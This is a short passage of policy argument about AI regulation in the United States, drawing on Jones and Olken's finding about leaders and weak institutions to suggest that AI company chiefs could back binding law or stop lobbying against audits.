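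Jones and Olken found that individual leaders made the most difference to growth where institutions did little to restrain them, which suggests how the two explanations fit together. The United States has few binding rules on training powerful AI, so for now a great deal depends on a few people's judgment. A strong law would make their personalities less important, which gives a worried chief executive a reason to support one. A company that stopped training might be replaced by a rival, but it could stop lobbying against audits without its rivals' agreement, and that could make a law that binds them more likely.
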